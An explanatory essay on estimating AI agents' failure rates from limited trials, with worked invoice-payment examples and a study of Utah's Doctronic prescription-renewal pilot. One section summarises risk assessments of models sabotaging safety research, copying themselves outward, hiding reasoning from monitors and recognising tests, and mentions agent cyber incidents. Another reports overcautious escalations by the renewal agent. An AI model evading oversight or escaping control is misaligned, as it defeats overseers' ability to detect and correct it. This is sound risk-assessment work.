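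The zero-event bound of 0.24% allows for those losses if the trial's invoices were a random sample of future ones, because it doesn't depend on what causes a loss. The precursor ratio and the tail forecast give lower figures because they assume that severe failures resemble the failures and risky cases already observed. If the cause exists only after release, as with attackers who ignore small trials, the zero-event bound fails too.

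*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) describes a similar problem for methods that alter a model to make failures common enough to measure. If the altered model rarely produces one form of the failure that the original does produce, the estimate can fall far below the true rate, even when the test records many failures.

The company can sort its failures by cause to roughly estimate the share of future tasks that will fail from a cause it hasn't seen. A formula developed by Alan Turing and I. J. Good divides the number of causes seen exactly once by the number of tasks in the trial. If two of the causes behind the 25 wrong payments occurred only once each, the estimate is 2 ÷ 1,250, or 0.16%. At a million payments a month, that is 1,600 failures a month from causes that didn't appear in the trial. The formula doesn't estimate how severe they would be.

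### From few observed problems to low catastrophic risk

AI developers have to judge the risk of catastrophes that have never happened. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses the risk that the company's models will act against its intentions in ways that contribute to a catastrophe, for example by sabotaging safety research or copying themselves to outside computers. The report covers Mythos 5 and Model 2, a somewhat more capable internal model, and concludes that the risk is low.

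Anthropic divides the risk into known misalignment, unknown misalignment that would appear in many situations, and unknown misalignment that would appear only in particular ones. For each, it multiplies the probability that the problem exists, the harm it would cause, and the share of that harm safeguards would not prevent. The company estimates these factors in words such as "unlikely" rather than numbers.

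The argument depends heavily on the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to evade Anthropic's oversight. In the company's tests, the models were poor at disguising their actions and at doing complex reasoning without writing it down. If the models can't hide serious misconduct, the fact that Anthropic hasn't seen any is good evidence that there is little of it. Anthropic adds that a model would probably need many attempts to cause a catastrophe, and that its monitoring would probably catch at least one.

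Repeated attempts make detection more likely if the monitors' mistakes are independent. Monitors with a 5% chance of catching each attempt would catch at least one of 100 attempts 99.4% of the time. But if they miss every attempt for the same reason, more attempts don't improve the chance of detection.

A clean record is more reassuring the more likely it is that a dangerous model would have caused a noticed incident by now. Suppose an assessor initially thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous. If a dangerous model would have had a 90% chance of causing a noticed incident, a clean record lowers the assessor's estimate to 1.1%. With only a 20% chance of such an incident, the estimate falls to 8.2%. More months of use add little reassurance if the model would misbehave only in a situation that hasn't arisen, or in a way nobody would notice.

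METR reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's Risk Report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) give as their best guess that the risk is indeed low, but they attribute this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to safeguards and alignment training. They call the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and are not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

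Anthropic acknowledges several of the same weaknesses in its report. It says that covert capabilities may be stronger than it believes, that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, and that some context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than expected. The individual claims implied a "very low" risk, but Anthropic settled on "low" because of this uncertainty.

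The cybersecurity incidents described earlier give some evidence about how reliably Anthropic notices problems. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who accepts several of the report's main claims, points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company found the first three only in a retrospective search prompted by events at OpenAI. The fourth occurred in January 2026, and Anthropic found it in August, while gathering transcripts for METR.

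That fourth incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. In March, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on the same model and agreed that the risk of catastrophe was "very low but not negligible". METR added that it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without major incidents. The January incident doesn't contradict that statement, because it happened in a test. But it went undetected for seven months, during which Anthropic's testing of the model appeared to have been free of incidents.

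Luck may also have contributed to the record. Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team in August and was about to join METR, considers it partly luck that Anthropic has had no incident as severe as the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face (*Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, 2026).

A developer can test its monitors with planted examples of misconduct, as the invoice company tests its accountant with planted errors. A high detection rate would make a clean record more informative, at least for misconduct like the planted examples. METR's other concern would remain. If the risk is low mainly because current models are not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, their clean record provides little reassurance about a more capable successor.

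## Adjusting a trial estimate for open deployment

Many ordinary failures happen often enough in a trial for a company to measure their rate, but that rate applies only to the trial's mix of tasks. If the company has recorded how that mix differs from the one it expects after release, it can adjust the rate. Statisticians call this transporting an estimate to a different target population.

Suppose the invoice agent submits 10,000 payments in its trial. It gets 18 of the 9,000 routine payments wrong (0.2%). The other 1,000 are complex, such as invoices that the company has already partly paid, and it gets 30 of those wrong (3%). Its overall failure rate is 0.48%. After release, the company expects 60% of payments to be routine and 40% complex. It multiplies each type's failure rate in the trial by that type's share after release, then adds the results:

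0.6 × 0.2% + 0.4 × 3% = 1.32%

The agent would fail almost three times as often as in the trial, although it is no worse at either type of payment. The adjusted rate is less certain, because it depends mostly on the 1,000 complex payments. Its 95% interval runs from about 0.9% to 1.7%, compared with about 0.35% to 0.6% for the trial's rate.

If the trial had no incidents, this calculation isn't useful because it gives zero for any mix of payments. The company can combine upper bounds instead. With a 97.5% bound for each type of payment, the chance that at least one is too low is at most 5%. The bounds are 0.041% for routine payments and 0.37% for complex ones, which gives a combined bound of 0.17% for the new mix. The ordinary 95% bound for the trial's mix is 0.03%.

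### When the adjustment is valid

*Extending inferences from a randomized trial to a new target population* (Dahabreh, Robertson and colleagues, 2018) sets out the conditions for applying a medical trial's results to patients outside it. Similar conditions apply to using an agent's failure rate in a supervised trial to estimate its failure rate in open deployment.

The recorded features must capture every relevant difference in risk between the trial and the target population. In the example, complex payments must be as likely to fail after release as they were in the trial. Suppose the trial office scans its invoices neatly, while other offices photograph theirs with a phone. The agent might fail on 3% of complex payments in the trial office and 6% in the others. If nobody recorded image quality, the company can't correct for it or detect the problem from the trial data.

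Every kind of case in the target population must also occur in the trial. The company can partly check this by comparing the trial log with a list of the payments it expects.

Finally, the agent and its supervision must stay the same, or the company must correct for the changes separately. If the accountant's checks will end, the company should first estimate the unsupervised failure rate for each type of payment, then weight those rates by the new mix of payments. A single correction for all payments would be wrong if she catches a larger share of the errors in complex payments than in routine ones.

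Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, combined the two kinds of correction for models that predict patients' test results. Both are needed because hospitals treat different mixes of patients and a result exists only if a doctor ordered the test. The researchers used real patient records with simulated outcomes, so they knew the right answer. In the three hospitals with unusual patient mixes, their method was the least biased, and methods that corrected for only one problem could be misleading. But when an unrecorded feature affected both the decision to test and the outcome, every method became more biased as that feature's influence grew.

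### Weighting by the inverse odds of participation

With two types of payment, the company can do the adjustment by hand. If it also records the currency, the amount, the file format and the supplier's history, many combinations will occur only once or twice, so the company will need a statistical model.

One option is to model which payments enter the trial. The company pools the trial's payments with a sample of the payments it expects after release. For each combination of features x, it estimates p(x), the probability that a payment in the pool came from the trial. Each trial payment then gets a weight equal to the inverse odds of participation:

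w = (1 − p(x)) ÷ p(x)

The adjusted failure rate is the total weight of the failed payments divided by the total weight of all trial payments, or Σwᵢyᵢ ÷ Σwᵢ, where yᵢ is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. The company needs to know the features of the target payments but not their outcomes, so it can make the calculation before release.

| | Routine | Complex |
|---|---|---|
| Payments in the trial | 9,000 | 1,000 |
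| Payments in the target sample | 6,000 | 4,000 |
| Probability of coming from the trial | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Weight | 0.67 | 4 |
| Failures in the trial | 18 | 30 |
| Weighted failures | 12 | 120 |

The weights add up to 10,000 and the weighted failures to 132, which gives 1.32% again. Inverse-odds weights suit a target population that excludes the trial's own cases, such as next year's payments. If the target includes the trial's cases, the right weight is 1/p(x), according to *Effect heterogeneity and variable selection for standardizing causal effects* (2016).

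Large weights make the estimate unstable because a few payments determine most of it. Suppose the trial had included only 20 complex payments, each representing 200 in the target sample. If the agent's true failure rate on complex payments is 3%, there is a 54% chance that all 20 succeed, which would give an estimate of 0.12%. A single failure would raise the estimate to 2.12%, so no trial result could bring it near the correct 1.32%.

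A common warning sign is a low effective sample size, (Σwᵢ)² ÷ Σwᵢ². This is 5,000 in the original example and about 124 with only 20 complex payments. Even 5,000 overstates the precision of the adjusted rate, because most failures have the larger weight. The rate is about as precise as one from 2,750 payments drawn at random from the target population.

A high effective sample size can also hide missing cases. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) used one chatbot's logged replies to estimate the quality of others. After they stabilised the weights, the effective sample size exceeded 80% of the log, yet the method ranked pairs of chatbots correctly only 47% of the time, about as often as chance. For chatbots that differed meaningfully from the logged one, only 19% to 49% of the logged replies were typical of the chatbot being assessed, and stabilising the weights could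 not supply the missing replies.

### Doubly robust estimation

The company could instead model the failures. It would use the trial to predict the failure probability g(x) for each combination of features, then average the predictions over the target sample. Doubly robust estimation combines this model with the weights. It starts with the average prediction and adds a weighted correction for the model's errors in the trial:

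(1/m) Σⱼ g(xⱼ) + (1/m) Σᵢ wᵢ(yᵢ − g(xᵢ))

Here m is the number of payments in the target sample, j runs over those payments, and i runs over the trial's payments.

Suppose the model wrongly predicts a 2% failure rate for complex payments. Its average prediction for the target is 0.92%. In the trial, however, the agent failed on 30 complex payments and the model predicted 20. Those ten extra failures have a weight of 4 each, so they add 40 failures per 10,000 payments, or 0.40 percentage points. The total is 1.32%. The method therefore gives the right answer if either the model or the weights are right, but not if both are wrong:

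| | Correct weights | Weight of 2 instead of 4 for complex payments |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicts 3% for complex payments | 1.32% | 1.32% |
| Model predicts 2% for complex payments | 1.32% | 1.12% |

Dahabreh and colleagues compared these methods in simulations where all the models were correct. With 200 trial participants from a cohort of 2,000 and strong selection, the weighted estimate had about 15 times the variance of the outcome model's estimate, and the doubly robust estimates had two to three times that model's variance. The researchers warn that combining a wrong outcome model with highly variable weights can do worse than using that model alone. Doubly robust methods also can't correct for a difference that nobody recorded.

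Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*, applied the approach to ratings of chatbot replies. The raters in a test may differ from the eventual users, and some raters skip the most sensitive material. In one experiment, the test conversations were about controversial topics, while the target conversations had no set topic. The researchers asked AI models to rate replies as people with particular characteristics would, and used those ratings to help predict the human ones. They measured how often each method's 95% interval contained the true average rating.

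| Method | Synthetic data | Helpfulness ratings | Harmfulness ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| Weighting alone | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| Prediction alone | 44% | 2% | 4% |
| Doubly robust, standard weights | 85% | 82% | 32% |
| Doubly robust, weights estimated in one step | 100% | 93% | 86% |

The last method performed much better than the others, though its intervals still contained the true value less than 95% of the time in two of the three datasets. Standard weights are calculated by dividing one estimate by another, which compounds their errors when the data are text. The tests were partly simulated, and an AI model supplied the "human" helpfulness ratings. They also involved estimating average ratings, which is easier than estimating how often an agent fails when failures are rare.

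### Tasks that the trial never included

Now suppose that after release 50% of payments are routine, 35% are complex, and 15% are in foreign currencies, which the trial excluded. The first two types add 0.5 × 0.2% + 0.35 × 3% = 1.15% to the overall failure rate. The agent might succeed on every foreign-currency payment or fail on all of them, so the overall rate is between 1.15% and 16.15%.

Zivich, Edwards and colleagues (2023), in *Transportability without positivity*, studied the same problem in a trial of text messages that offered people tests for sexually transmitted infections. They kept only the men's data and tried to estimate the effect at a clinic where 57% of patients were women. They considered three solutions, which would give the company these results:

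| Solution | Failure rate | What the company must accept |
|---|---|---|
| Leave foreign payments out of the target | 1.35% | The rate covers only the other 85% of payments |
| Treat foreign payments as complex ones | 1.60% | Both types fail equally often |
| Use outside evidence that 1% to 10% of foreign payments fail | 1.30% to 2.65% | The evidence applies to this agent |

Zivich and colleagues prefer the third solution because it answers the original question and makes the uncertainty explicit. Ignoring the difference between men and women amounts to assuming that it has no effect. The third solution depends on good outside evidence, and a company with a new kind of agent may have little.

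The company doesn't have to leave out every unusual case. *Partially Retargeted Balancing Weights for Causal Effect Estimation Under Positivity Violations* (2025) describes a way to change the target population on some features and keep it fixed on others. For example, the company could limit its claim to smaller payments while keeping the expected mix of suppliers.

A small extra trial may help more than any of these adjustments. If the agent handles 100 randomly chosen foreign payments without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate for foreign payments is about 3%. The top of the range for the overall failure rate then falls from 16.15% to about 1.6%, ignoring sampling error in the other two types.

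### How strong would an unrecorded difference have to be?

A sensitivity analysis shows how large an unrecorded difference would have to be to change a decision. Suppose the company will end the accountant's checks only if the failure rate is below 2%. With 60% routine and 40% complex payments, its estimate is 1.32%, which is 0.68 percentage points below that limit.

Dahabreh, Robins and colleagues (2019), in *Sensitivity analysis using bias functions for studies extending inferences*, assume a difference between the trial and the target within each recorded type, and subtract it from the estimate. The company can vary the assumed difference until the adjusted estimate crosses the 2% threshold. If routine payments still fail 0.2% of the time, this happens when complex payments fail 4.7% of the time after release, compared with 3% in the trial. People who know the other offices can then judge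 whether such an increase is plausible.

If the company suspects a particular cause, it can be more specific. Asiaee, Pal and Huling (2026) show in *Omitted-Variable Sensitivity Analysis for Generalizing Randomized Trials* that, under a linear model, the error in a transported treatment effect equals how strongly an unrecorded feature changes the effect, multiplied by the feature's imbalance between the trial and the target. The same calculation works for a failure rate. If handwriting on an invoice raises the failure rate by 5 percentage points among otherwise similar payments, the share of handwritten invoices would have to be about 14 points higher after release than in the trial to use up the margin. If handwriting adds only 2 points, the share would have to be 34 points higher.

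Complexity, a recorded feature, adds 0.84 percentage points to the failure rate after release, because complex payments fail 2.8 points more often than routine ones and their share rises by 30 points. An unrecorded feature would need about 80% of that effect to push the rate to 2%. If staff believe that complexity causes most of the agent's errors, they have some reason to trust the estimate.

Huang (2022), in *Sensitivity Analysis in the Generalization of Experimental Results*, summarises this kind of reasoning in a "robustness value", which measures how strong the influence of omitted features must be to change an estimate by a given amount. As an example, she uses the results of a job-training programme in Omaha, Nebraska, to estimate its effect on women's earnings at 15 other sites. Those sites have their own results, so the actual error can be calculated.

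A conclusion can be more fragile than it looks from the central estimate, because that estimate may be off by chance. If the agent's adjusted failure rate is actually 1.7%, near the top of its interval, an unrecorded difference of 0.3 points is enough to reach the threshold. *Sensitivity Analysis when Generalizing Causal Effects from Multiple Studies* (2025) similarly reports an estimated effect that was quite robust to an omitted feature, but would have become statistically insignificant if that feature were 2.35 times as strong as the mother's education.

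### Trial designs that need less adjustment

**Random selection of cases.** If the company draws the trial's payments at random from those it expects to handle, it knows each payment's chance of inclusion and doesn't need a model to estimate it. It can also include more of the risky payments. With 5,000 routine and 5,000 complex payments, the standard error of the adjusted rate in the main example would be about 0.10 percentage points, compared with 0.22 for the original trial, which was the same size.

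Besides counting refusals, the company can record the features of everyone it invited, as researchers did in a heart surgery trial that Dahabreh and colleagues reanalysed. Of 2,099 eligible patients, 1,319 declined to have their treatment assigned at random. Among the participants, surgery lowered ten-year deaths by an estimated 3.0 percentage points compared with drugs alone. Adjusting for the features of those who declined reduced the estimate to between 1.3 and 1.9 points, although all the intervals included zero. Ethically, random selection can't replace consent or justify giving an untested agent a case where an error could cause irreversible harm.

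In a shadow run, the agent works on real cases but nobody acts on its output. This suits long tasks less well, but it can cover the full mix of real cases, including those too dangerous for a live trial. It can also expose serious problems. *The silent trial* describes a model that predicted kidney obstruction in infants. Its AUROC fell from 0.90 in development to 0.50 on new patients, which is no better than guessing. The researchers found that the new data differed in the patients' ages, the affected side and the image format. After they addressed these differences, the model scored 0.85 to 0.91 on two further sets of patients.

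In a robotics experiment reported in *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026), shadow running caught 40% of the faults detected in software updates, and earlier sandbox tests caught the rest. Some faults appeared only under live timing. Healthcare still has no formal guidance on how to run or report shadow trials, according to a 2026 review cited in *Clinical AI Beyond Development*.

A shadow trial is ethically difficult because the software may detect something important that the people in charge have missed. In *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, researchers hid the system's findings from doctors and reviewed them later, using anonymised data. This protected patients from false alarms, but it could also delay treatment if only the system had detected a tumour. A shadow trial therefore needs a rule for when someone must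 look at an urgent finding and act on it.

**Randomly varied supervision.** The company could let a random 10% of payments go through without the accountant's approval and check them all the next day. The difference in incident rates between these payments and the rest would estimate the effect of her checks, without replay or assumptions about her sensitivity. Random selection also avoids the selective labels problem, because it doesn't depend on her judgement.

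The drawback is that the company knowingly removes a protection. If it limits the experiment to payments under €500 and the agent fails on 1.32% of them, 1,000 unchecked payments would produce about 13 errors, with an expected total loss of at most about €6,600. The company can accept that loss or compensate whoever suffers it. It could not justify the same experiment with drug doses, because a missed error might injure a patient.

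*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends moving from tests and simulations to a shadow run, then to a limited release, and then to full use once the developer has tested its monitoring and its ability to undo the release. At each stage, the developer can audit a random sample of tasks, including ones that look successful, and compare the failure rate with its forecast. Suppose it forecast a rate of 1.32% but finds 30 failures in an audit of 1,000 payments. The 95% interval for the actual rate is about 2.0% to 4.3%, so the forecast was too low and the developer should stop expanding the release.

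Landesberg and Narayan used a similar check on the AI judge that scored their chatbots. They calibrated the judge's scores on one chatbot, then tested the calibrated scores against a small sample of more reliable ratings for each of the others. The calibration worked for three chatbots but failed for a deliberately unhelpful one. Such a check can't protect the first users, who face faults nobody has found yet. These users should know that they are early users, and they should have a real alternative. They should not be the people least able to absorb a loss. Auditors may also need to read private records.

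**A human comparison group.** A failure rate of 1.32% may be acceptable if people fail more often, and the company can find out by randomly assigning some payments to clerks. But this comparison also depends on the mix of tasks. Suppose clerks fail on 0.4% of routine payments and 2% of complex ones. They would fail more often than the agent in the original trial (0.56% versus 0.48%) but less often after release (1.04% versus 1.32%), so a company that looked only at the trial's averages would choose the agent when clerks would make fewer errors.

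*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns that people in a comparison group may use AI without permission, and that a developer may update the model during a study. Researchers should monitor AI use and keep the model version fixed. They also need a rule for stopping early, because once one group is clearly causing more harm, it is hard to justify assigning it more cases just to get a precise estimate.

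### Do open-ended agents have a target population?

All of these methods require the company to describe the tasks the agent will face. That may be impossible for an agent that can use any website or program, because there is no complete list of future tasks to sample from, and users will invent new ones when they learn what the agent can do. The agent can also change its own workload. For example, if it handles refunds quickly, customers may start requesting more of them.

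Some theoretical work supports this objection. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) allows the mix of tasks in deployment to change with the agent's state. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that an agent's behaviour can alter the situations it encounters even when the rules of its environment stay the same. On this view, a single failure rate for the agent has no clear meaning, and reweighting makes it look more precise than it is.

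A company can still make a narrow claim. *READY or Not* evaluates an agent for one named workflow, with a specified oversight policy and reliability target. The final profile lists the assumptions behind the result and the conditions under which it holds. For the invoice agent, the earlier claim about small domestic payments could also specify the model version, a three-month period and which payments the accountant reviews.

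Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, propose that when the evidence supports only a range of values, an institution should restrict how it uses a system unless its decision is justified at every value in that range. Under this test, a company that can tolerate a 2% failure rate could not release an agent without restrictions if the agent's rate might be anywhere from 1.15% to 16.15%. It could instead block foreign payments and rely on the estimate of 1.35% for the rest, subject to the uncertainty in that estimate.

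The narrow claim is convincing only if the company enforces its limits. Suppose 2% of payments fall outside those limits because users get around the rules, and the agent's failure rate on them is unknown. Even if the rate inside the limits is exactly 1.32%, the overall rate could be as high as 0.98 × 1.32% + 2%, or about 3.3%. The objection is therefore strongest for a general-purpose assistant with broad permissions, where unfamiliar tasks may make up a large and changing share of the work. If an agent's software rejects every payment outside the tested limits, the company can define the target population well enough to estimate a rate.

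## The Utah prescription renewal pilot

In Utah, the health technology company Doctronic has been testing an agent with narrow, enforceable limits. The agent can only renew existing prescriptions, and only for about 190 drugs. These limits make its target population much easier to define than that of a general-purpose assistant. Its failure rate is still difficult to estimate, because the first published results were percentages without the number of cases, and the physicians who checked the agent's work relied on information it had collected.

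### How the agent renews a prescription

A patient creates an account, proves her identity and photographs the label of her current medicine. The agent reads the label and looks for a more recent prescription in Surescripts, a national database of dispensed drugs. It then asks what the drug is for and whether it works. It also asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and laboratory tests. If the answers fit its guidelines, it sends her pharmacy a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise it escalates the case to a physician. It can't start a new drug or change a dose, and the patient or the pharmacist can ask for a physician to review the request.

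The law normally reserves prescription renewal decisions for licensed professionals. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, created in 2024, runs a regulatory sandbox in which it can relax a state rule for one company if the authority that enforces the rule agrees. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms for Doctronic. The parties signed it in October 2025, despite the word "Draft" in its title. The state's licensing division agreed not to enforce certain rules against the company for 12 months, but patients kept their right to sue.

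### The three phases

The signed agreement reduces supervision in steps:

| Phase | Patients | Physician review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

Press accounts gave different rules. Fortune (2026) reported in January that, according to the co-founder, physicians would review 250 renewals in each medication category and then a random 10%. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* also describes phase two as a 10% sample.

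The state later changed the rule for leaving phase one. The agreement originally set a single threshold of 250 patients. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each medication group now advances separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group and with the office's approval. The office does not date the change, but its answers also cover pilots for acne care and physical therapy that were new in early October, when *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reported on them. The separate thresholds were therefore in place by about October 2026, though the company was already describing something similar in January.

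The state's documents do not support the 10% figure for phase two. In April, the state still described phase two as physician review soon after each prescription, with random sampling only in phase three. The office's list of changes to the contract includes new criteria for entering phase two, but no change to how physicians review renewals in that phase.

The unit also changed, from patients in the signed agreement to prescriptions in the new rule. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that many users quickly return for a second or third prescription. If so, 250 prescriptions could come from far fewer than 250 patients, and they would provide less information than 250 different patients' renewals would, because one patient's renewals have much in common.

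In early July, physicians were still reviewing every renewal and the company expected to move to full automation soon, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026).

### The first results

In May, the state published results from the first five months, based on reviews by Doctronic's own physicians.

| Result | Share |
|---|---|
| Agent recommended renewal | 72% of cases |
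| First physician agreed | 91% of recommended renewals |
| At least one of two physicians agreed | 97% of recommended renewals |
| Agent escalated the case | 28% of cases |
| Physician judged the escalation appropriate | 69% of escalations |

TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* says that in the 9% of recommended renewals where the first physician didn't agree, that physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. A second physician then reviewed the case. Physicians considered the remaining 31% of escalations too cautious. Neither Fierce Healthcare nor TechTarget gives the number of cases, so readers can't calculate a confidence interval for any of these percentages.

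The figures provide some evidence that the agent can distinguish suitable renewals from unsuitable ones. Across all cases, the first physician agreed with it about 85% of the time (0.72 × 91% + 0.28 × 69%). If "too cautious" means that the physician would have renewed the prescription, physicians favoured renewal in about 74% of all cases, so they would have agreed that often with an agent that recommended every renewal. The pilot's agent did better than this, but by much less than a headline figure of 97% suggests.

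The 97% figure is higher than the 91% because only disputed renewals got a second opinion. Out of 1,000 recommended renewals, the first physician would approve 910 and question 90. The second would approve about 60 of those 90, which brings the total to 970. If a second physician had also reviewed the 910 approved renewals and questioned 6% of them, both physicians would have approved only about 855 of the 1,000, or 86%. Counting approval by either physician can only raise the agreement rate, and it raises the rate most for a poor agent. If first physicians had agreed with only 70% of recommendations and second physicians had approved two-thirds of the rest, the published figure would have been 90%.

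In slides titled *Healthcare AI*, the state told its medical board that reviewers agreed with the agent as often as they agreed with each other. Testing this claim would require a blind second review of a random sample of cases. The second opinions in the May results can't be used for this because they all concern disputed cases, where disagreement is most likely.

Even perfect agreement would not show that the renewals were correct. The physicians judged whether each renewal was appropriate from the information the agent had collected. Suppose a patient taking metformin, a diabetes drug, has developed kidney disease and doesn't mention it. The agent recommends renewal, the physician sees nothing wrong, and the case counts as an agreement. A disagreement doesn't prove that the agent was wrong either, since some physicians ask for a blood test that others consider unnecessary. The physicians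 also knew that the agent had recommended renewal, which may have made them more willing to approve it.

### Requests from January to September

More data became public on 22 October, when the radio station KUER published a story by the Utah Investigative Journalism Project based on the company's reports to the state. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) summarises the main figures. Doctronic received 2,317 refill requests from January through September, and the agent completed fewer than 600 of them. In 13 of the renewals that physicians reviewed, they flagged safety concerns and both reviewers disagreed with the agent.

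Fewer than 600 of 2,317 is less than 26%, far below the 72% of cases in which the agent recommended renewal during the first five months. The two percentages probably have different denominators. The May results may exclude anyone who made a request but gave up, failed the identity check or asked for a drug that wasn't on the list. If so, the published agreement rates apply only to patients who got through the earlier steps.

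These 13 flagged renewals are 0.56% of the 2,317 requests received, with a 95% interval of about 0.3% to 1.0%. This is a poor measure of the agent's reliability, because most requests never led to a completed renewal and so couldn't have led to a faulty one. The rate per reviewed renewal would be more useful, but the number reviewed isn't given. If all the reviewed renewals were among the fewer than 600 that the agent completed, at least 2.2% of them were flagged. At that rate, two physicians would object to about 220 of every 10,000 renewals.

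The later count of 13 safety flags and the company's figure of 97% agreement could describe much the same performance. If neither physician agreed with about 3% of renewals throughout the period, 13 such cases would imply roughly 370 to 520 renewals in total, allowing for rounding.

During phase one of the pilot, a physician could stop a faulty renewal before it reached the pharmacy, so the 13 flags are not 13 incidents. The count also excludes errors that at least one reviewer missed, so it is incomplete. Estimating the harm from unsupervised renewals would require examining what each of the 13 patients was taking and what would probably have happened if the renewal had gone through.

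### Could a poor system pass the gate?

Suppose the state lets the agent advance if physicians find no serious error in 250 renewals, where a serious error is one that could badly injure a patient. The table shows how often agents with different error rates would pass, assuming the physicians catch every serious error and the renewals are independent.

| True rate of serious errors | Chance of none in 250 | Chance of none in 1,250 | Serious errors in 100,000 renewals |
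|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | Under 0.01% | 1,000 |
| 0.5% | 29% | 0.2% | 500 |
| 0.1% | 78% | 29% | 100 |

The gate would stop most agents that make a serious error once in 100 renewals, but it would often pass agents that make one once in 200. If reviewers catch only 60% of serious errors, an agent with a 1% error rate has a 22% chance of passing instead of 8%.

For the next 1,000 patients, physicians review each renewal after it is issued. This makes the evidence much stronger, but patients may already have the drug when a physician finds an error. Detection slows down in phase three. Suppose the agent renews 1,000 prescriptions a month with a serious error rate of 0.5%, and physicians review 5% of them. The monthly sample of 50 would have a 78% chance of containing no serious errors. Physicians would need a year of samples to have a 95% chance of finding at least one, and by then the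 agent would have made about 60 serious errors.

Separate gates for each medication group make it easier to detect problems with less common drugs. Suppose only five of the first 250 renewals are for blood thinners, and the agent makes serious errors in 10% of such cases. There is a 59% chance that none of the five would contain a serious error. If physicians instead reviewed 250 blood thinner renewals and caught every serious error, they would almost certainly find the problem.

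However, more gates give a poor agent more chances to pass one. The drug list in the signed agreement has at least nine classes. If the agent had a serious error rate of 1% in each of nine groups, there would be a 53% chance that at least one group passed without a serious error. The state should therefore consider the results from all groups before advancing any of them.

The separate gates would also take much longer to complete. If only renewals that the agent completed count, the fewer than 600 from the first nine months could bring at most two groups to 250. Nine groups would need 2,250, which would take almost three years at that pace. The original agreement lasts one year.

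All these probabilities assume a rule that isn't in the agreement. The agreement lists three measures for phase one: the share of requests the agent approves, the share of its decisions physicians agree with, and the share of prescriptions that reach the pharmacy. It sets no pass mark for any of them. Officials wrote in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that Doctronic must show "consistent safety" before phase two, but they didn't give a number either.

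The office has published a threshold for its newer pilots, in which AI systems diagnose and treat a few mild conditions. The systems must agree with physicians at least 95% of the time and miss no "hard stops", which are cases they must always refuse or hand over. If the 95% requirement applied to Doctronic, the agent would fail on the first physician's figure of 91% but pass on the "either physician" figure of 97%, so the state would also have to specify which measure to use.

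An agreement rate also gives every disagreement the same weight. A 95% pass mark would allow 12 disputed renewals in 250, whether the physicians wanted a routine blood test or thought the drug would cause a haemorrhage. A better rule would set a separate limit for serious errors and use an upper bound on their rate that accounts for the number of cases.

### Drugs, patients and missing records

The pilot excludes controlled substances, injectable drugs and short courses of antibiotics. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the office says the list also excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, and uses this to argue that patients' full medical records would improve safety only modestly. But the signed list includes metformin and levothyroxine, a thyroid drug. In the same memorandum, the office cites kidney tests for metformin as an example of useful information in those records,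 and proposes requiring current laboratory values before the agent renews certain blood thinners. The list therefore excludes some of the most dangerous cases, but not every case in which a missing test result matters.

The office has since removed butalbital and flecainide from the list. Flecainide treats irregular heartbeats, and members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards had raised concerns about drugs of this type. Removing it should make later renewals safer, but the earlier results come from a slightly different mix of drugs.

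The agent may change too. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals because physicians had found many escalations too cautious. These overcautious escalations make up about 9% of all cases (0.28 × 31%). If the agent approved them, it would probably also approve some cases that needed a physician, and the 91% agreement rate would no longer apply. The office has said it is not in a hurry for this change.

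Surescripts shows which drugs a patient has collected. It doesn't reliably show blood pressure, test results, new diagnoses, or a hospital's decision to stop a drug. The office proposed that Doctronic encourage patients to share their medical records or accept a free video appointment, and record the reasons of those who decline. This would preserve access for people without a regular doctor. However, some patients' renewals would still lack this information, and those patients may be at higher risk than the ones who share their records.

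The office acknowledges "an unknown self-selection bias in users". Patients who use the service could be healthier than average because they feel no need to see a doctor, or less healthy because they can't get an appointment. Comparing them with other Utah patients taking the same drugs, by age, number of medicines and recent hospital visits, would help show which effect is larger.

### How harm would reach the record

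About three months after launch, the office reported in a status update on its page *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that neither Doctronic nor the public had told it of a serious safety incident. Doctronic had also rated its disagreements with physicians, and none exceeded "minor-to-moderate risk".

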